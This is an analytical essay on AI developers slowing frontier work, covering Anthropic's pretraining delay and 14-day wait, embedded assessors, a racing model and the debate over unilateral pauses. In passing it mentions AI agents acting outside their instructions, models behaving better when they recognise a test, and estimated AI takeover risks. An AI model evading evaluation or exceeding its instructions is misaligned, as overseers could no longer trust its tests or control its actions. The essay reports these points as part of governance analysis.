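| Who | Six METR researchers | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| How long | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months for Apollo's team of six, six weeks for Transluce |
| What they examine | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | A separate topic for each, such as METR's study of the largest reinforcement learning run so far |
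| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | No company veto, and redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

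Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired that autumn, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in, so he knows how such access works, but he also has a grievance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

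GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after Altman's promise, calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A six-week pilot doesn't meet the first of these. Apollo's two planned reports would be frequent enough while its pilot lasts, but its four-month agreement doesn't guarantee a third.

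Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say plainly that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. That makes it harder to credit Anthropic's example for the program. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, keeping an agreement with the government, trying to repair its reputation after the break-in, or all three.

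Still, this is the best example so far of one developer's unilateral step spreading to a rival. Altman matched the commitment in words within hours, and OpenAI put part of it into practice within about two months. The step required fairly little sacrifice and doesn't require either company to slow down, though it can create pressure to do so. According to NPR, METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work led to new calls for regulation.

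### Slowing down after the endorsements

Anthropic went furthest in slowing its own work. Lotz reports that it paused general releases, delayed its next pretraining run and, by November 30, had adopted an experimental waiting period. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

Unlike a delayed release, the 14-day wait applies to development, but it is short. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can manage grows by about 9% in 14 days. Amodei presents the rule as a small first step toward a speed limit, and it could be useful practice for a longer wait.

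OpenAI's main slowdown came before the September endorsements, so it can't count as follow-through on them, but its stricter security and monitoring continued afterward. In late November it proposed shared safety checks for the industry, and Amodei proposed a law. Shared limits on the pace of development were still proposals more than two months after the chief executives agreed that the field should slow down.

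Google DeepMind and SpaceX had endorsed the direction without promising any particular measure. Google kept releasing new Gemini models in October and November, and one of them briefly took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. The White House accord covers audits and internal controls, not the pace of development. This gives outsiders little reason to believe that the endorsements changed either company's pace. Either company could still have slowed down privately, since a company can release finished models while delaying the next ones.

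### Other explanations for what rivals did

Four cases are a small sample, and probably not a typical one. People know about them because a company announced that it was holding back or because a dispute became public. A developer that quietly shelves a model leaves little to study. Anthropic's decision not to release an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 became widely known only later. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the race that Anthropic had hoped not to start. That case fits the replaceability claim well, but nobody knows how many times a developer made a similar decision and no rival filled the gap.

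Nobody can observe what would have happened if the developers had not held back. If OpenAI had not paused in July, Astra might have come out in August, or another accident might have delayed it until winter. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, the release might have caused enough damage for governments to restrict the whole industry. Estimating the delay caused by holding back requires guessing at such alternatives, because the published dates show only what did happen.

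Shared alarm makes it especially hard to judge whether one company influenced another. Сизов reports that new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two between late August and mid-October. Each company had reason to improve its containment and invite inspectors whatever the others did, so a company that took these steps after a competitor wasn't necessarily copying it.

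Developers also tended to hold back when doing so cost them relatively little money. In 2019 OpenAI had no business selling GPT-2. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when it had too few chips to serve its existing customers. It announced its training delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which completed an $81 billion share sale, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A company under more financial pressure might have chosen differently, though the timing doesn't make these decisions insincere.

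The Pentagon refusal is the main exception. The contract was small for Anthropic, but the government's retaliation threatened a much larger share of its business. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that it sometimes had less choice than it appeared to have.

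A short pause is also a weak test of whether rivals would take over. A competitor gains little by rushing to fill a gap that will close in two weeks, and it has little time to hire people or lease chips. A leader that stopped for a year would give its rivals both the time and the motive to take its place, but no leading developer has tried this.

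## What could a leader do with its lead?

A leader can make a difference by pausing for less than a year. By the formula min(P, L), it can delay the frontier by up to the length of its lead and still be first when it resumes, provided its rivals don't speed up. A developer that sincerely believes it is both ahead and replaceable therefore has a reason not to stop permanently, but its replaceability is not a reason to hurry while it is ahead. Using some or all of the lead time for safety work is known as spending the lead.

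### Now or later

Some developers have had much more of a lead to use than others. Since September 2024, OpenAI has led by as much as seven months, while Google DeepMind's lead has never reached one month. Meta and xAI haven't led at all.

A leader that wants to use its lead to slow down might still have a good reason to wait. A month's delay may hold back more capability later than it would now, and researchers could use that month to study models closer to the dangerous ones. Scott Alexander's plan, in which careful companies save their lead until AI is about to become truly dangerous, depends on this timing.

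A developer can't save a lead for later. OpenAI, for example, lost first place in June 2026 after holding it for six months. To be ahead at the critical time, a developer must keep racing until then, and its rivals learn from its progress. Mowshowitz objects that advancing capabilities uses up the time left before the most dangerous systems arrive. Racing shortens that time immediately, but it helps only if the developer is still ahead when it matters.

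### A race between self-interested teams

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.

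A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 - e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s - D. Winning that way is worth about s - D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 - e), where e is the fraction of a win's value that a team loses when a rival wins instead. The second team therefore prefers to lose if s is at most D/e. The leader can choose that safety level and still win, so the probability of disaster is 1 - D/e, or zero if D is at least e.

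For example, suppose full precautions would set a team back six months and the leader is three months ahead, so D is 0.5. If e, the enmity between the teams, is 1, the leader takes half the precautions and the probability of disaster is 50%. If e is 0.5, the leader takes full precautions. Halving the enmity makes the race as safe as doubling the lead would.

The leader in this model cares only about its own payoff, yet it gives up its whole lead to take precautions, because winning by a wide margin is no better than winning narrowly. When e is below 1, it can give up even more than its lead, since the second team would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly. Real developers have reasons to keep some of their lead, because their race has many rounds and being ahead in one brings in money for the next. Still, a close rival can explain why a leader takes few precautions, but not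 why it takes fewer than its lead allows.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because it narrows the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn at random from a fixed range, the average gap between first and second is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

In the 2013 model, surprisingly, danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If teams in a close race have full information, a small cut in precautions by the trailing team is certain to change the winner. A team that doesn't know where it stands would only slightly improve its chance of winning by making the same cut. On this view, public rankings could make a close race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, hidden progress makes racing more tempting. Their model is probably the better guide here,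 because AI developers watch one another for years, whereas teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other.

### Anthropic's rule for a clear lead

Anthropic has promised in writing to use its lead, in the clear-lead commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If no competitor will soon match its "highly capable" model, Anthropic must hold back until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay therefore lasts as long as the safety work or the lead, whichever is shorter, or min(P, L).

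The text in force from July 8, 2026 doesn't define "soon" or "significant", or specify a number of months, a test for comparing models or an outside judge. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides how to interpret it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the rule applies, and will have to use its "best judgment". If a rival three or four months behind counts as arriving "soon", the rule would have covered few of the leads since 2024, because the median lead was 3.4 months. The delay is also harder to start than to end, because starting it requires clear evidence about rivals, while ending it requires only a change of belief.

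The safety argument itself would be demanding. For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer show three things:

- Attackers, including those backed by leading states, are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.
- Malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could not get significant help from it in causing one.
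- The model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

A developer would struggle to establish all of this in three months. If the lead ran out first, this rule would no longer stop Anthropic from going ahead without the argument.

The condition about capability may already hold, since Anthropic declared the research threshold met in its amended share filing in November. That month, Ortutay reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's own test is stricter, requiring progress twice as fast as Anthropic's best sustained pace without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. If the threshold is met, the rule depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are. In mid-November OpenAI's best released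 model was almost level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding clear evidence that no competitor was near.

Anthropic can also pause when the rule doesn't apply. Some readers found the first text of version 3 unclear on this, and Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April. In the policy, Anthropic now promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases if doing so would make its models safer. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy with its board's approval, and it revised the policy four times between February and July.

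OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A follower that did this would give the leader much more time. But OpenAI would have to accept that the leader was careful enough, which it would probably rarely do if, as Buterin argues, every company thinks of itself as the good guys.

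### Six weeks and 14 days

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and presented it as a voluntary choice.

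Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though the count doesn't measure their severity. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which could slow its research more directly than delaying a public release. Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

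A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement. OpenAI quickly moved chips from Astra to other models in August, which shows why the question matters. METR's team inside Anthropic could help answer it by checking how the company used its chips in December.

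If the delay is real, it may be longer than Anthropic's lead, given how close OpenAI was in November. If Anthropic was only two weeks ahead, its delay would hold back the frontier by about two weeks and then put OpenAI in front. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors therefore didn't obviously mind the risk, though the essay may not have caused the rise.

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only research meant to make future models more capable. The company can still use the new model for safety work and older models for any research, so the wait will probably delay the next model by less than 14 days. The rule covers models that advance "the frontier". If that means the whole industry's frontier, the rule applies only when Anthropic is ahead, which would make it another rule for using a lead.

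In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer grossly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the rule would delay that point by a total of 84 days.

Häggström's 84 days, or 14 days for each of six generations, would still use up most of a typical leader's lead. The median lead is 3.4 months, or about 103 days. Spread over six generations, that would allow a wait of about 17 days each time, if every wait delayed the next model in full and rivals never waited. Adding the six-week pretraining delay brings the total to 126 days, which is more than the typical lead. So 14 days may be far too short to make AI safe and also about as long as a leader can wait by itself without losing first place.

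The same calculation helps explain why Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. A leader that waited 90 days alone would use up a typical lead after one model. If every developer waited, the leader would keep its place, and the wait could be as long as safety required. Häggström thinks Amodei should adopt the longer wait even if his rivals don't, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that.

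### How much a few months could buy

Even if a leader used its whole lead, it would usually have only a few months. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated the risk of AI systems taking over under different conditions.

| Conditions | Time available for safety | Estimated takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| A strong international agreement | About ten years | 7% |
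| The US government treats a longer American lead as a top priority | One to three years | 13% |
| The leading company is willing to spend much of its lead | Some of a lead of two to nine months | 20% |
| The leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, but a small group of its staff does | Little | 45% |

A three-month lead is near the bottom of the range in the third row. Greenblatt therefore thinks even a leader willing to use up a short lead would face a risk of roughly one in five. A lead of one to three years would reduce that risk by about a third. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and no experiment could confirm them.

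The largest drop in the table, from 45% to 20%, comes when the leading company becomes willing to spend its lead on safety. The extra time can't explain all of that drop, because a company that takes the danger seriously would probably also do better safety work each month. But if Greenblatt is even roughly right, a lead of a few months matters, though it would still leave a 20% risk of a takeover, which few people would accept if they had any alternative.

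How much a developer can do in a few months also depends on the task. Anthropic fixed thousands of security flaws within weeks. Finding out whether a model has dangerous goals could take much longer, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. A developer could reach the end of its lead with inconclusive results. OpenAI's Sam Altman described a third use for the time in a podcast interview quoted by Axios, saying developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden around" new capabilities. Hospitals and power companies that have to replace old software would need more than a few months.

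Extra time helps only if the developer uses it well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. Adler wanted companies to slow down in predictable, verifiable ways and to spend the time on serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### The debate over a longer pause

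If a few months aren't enough, a leader could pause for longer than its lead or shut down altogether, but it would lose first place. People who worry about AI argued over this throughout November 2026, though they agreed on more than their tone suggested. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. The main disagreement is over what a company should do if it can get neither pause.

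Supporters of a unilateral pause expect it to put pressure on rivals and governments. Vitalik Buterin says that when people believe AI could soon destroy the world but keep building it at full speed, outsiders naturally wonder whether they are "some kind of death cult". A company that gave up revenue and first place would be much harder to accuse of exaggerating the danger for profit.

Irving defends a limited pause, in which the company resumes training if nobody else pauses. If the pause lasts no longer than the company's lead, the company will be at least level with its nearest rival when it restarts, so it could sincerely believe both claims and still pause. Irving also disputes that companies would more easily agree to pause on condition that others do. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's rule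 for a clear lead has the same weakness.

Opponents doubt that the pressure would last. A company can shock the public only once by stopping, and if governments did nothing in the following weeks, it would have wasted its strongest signal. Events in 2026 support both sides. The Mythos disclosure and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation both seem to have affected politics in Washington, which suggests that governments do respond to alarms. But neither required Anthropic to stop development.

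Opponents also expect that a company that stopped would lose its influence and the revenue that pays for its safety research. How much it would lose depends on how far behind it fell. Amodei concedes that a company can still raise its rivals' standards from second place, and Mowshowitz uses this to question whether Anthropic needs to race for first. An indefinite pause could also bankrupt Anthropic, which would leave it with little influence.

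Opponents of a pause most often argue that a less careful company would take the lead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies can afford expensive precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would make a pause now premature. Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. Decker's reasoning supports a company staying ahead only if it uses some of that lead to take precautions.

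Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers alone, stopping looks like a mistake.

But the comparison is incomplete, because Anthropic might not get there first even if it continues, and its stopping might lead to a coordinated slowdown. Suppose such a slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. If Anthropic were certain to win by continuing, stopping would be better only if it had more than a 57% chance of causing the slowdown. If Anthropic had a 40% chance of winning, that threshold would fall to 23%. So the less secure a company's lead, the smaller the chance of persuading others it needs to justify stopping. The calculation leaves out the value of any delay, which would favor stopping.

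Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, also raises a legal problem. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and good intentions are not enough of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public. Companies could more easily defend common safety tests than a joint limit on how fast they improve their models. A law that imposed Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait on every developer would avoid most of this problem, and a leader that uses up its lead without consulting its rivals has made no agreement for antitrust law to restrict.
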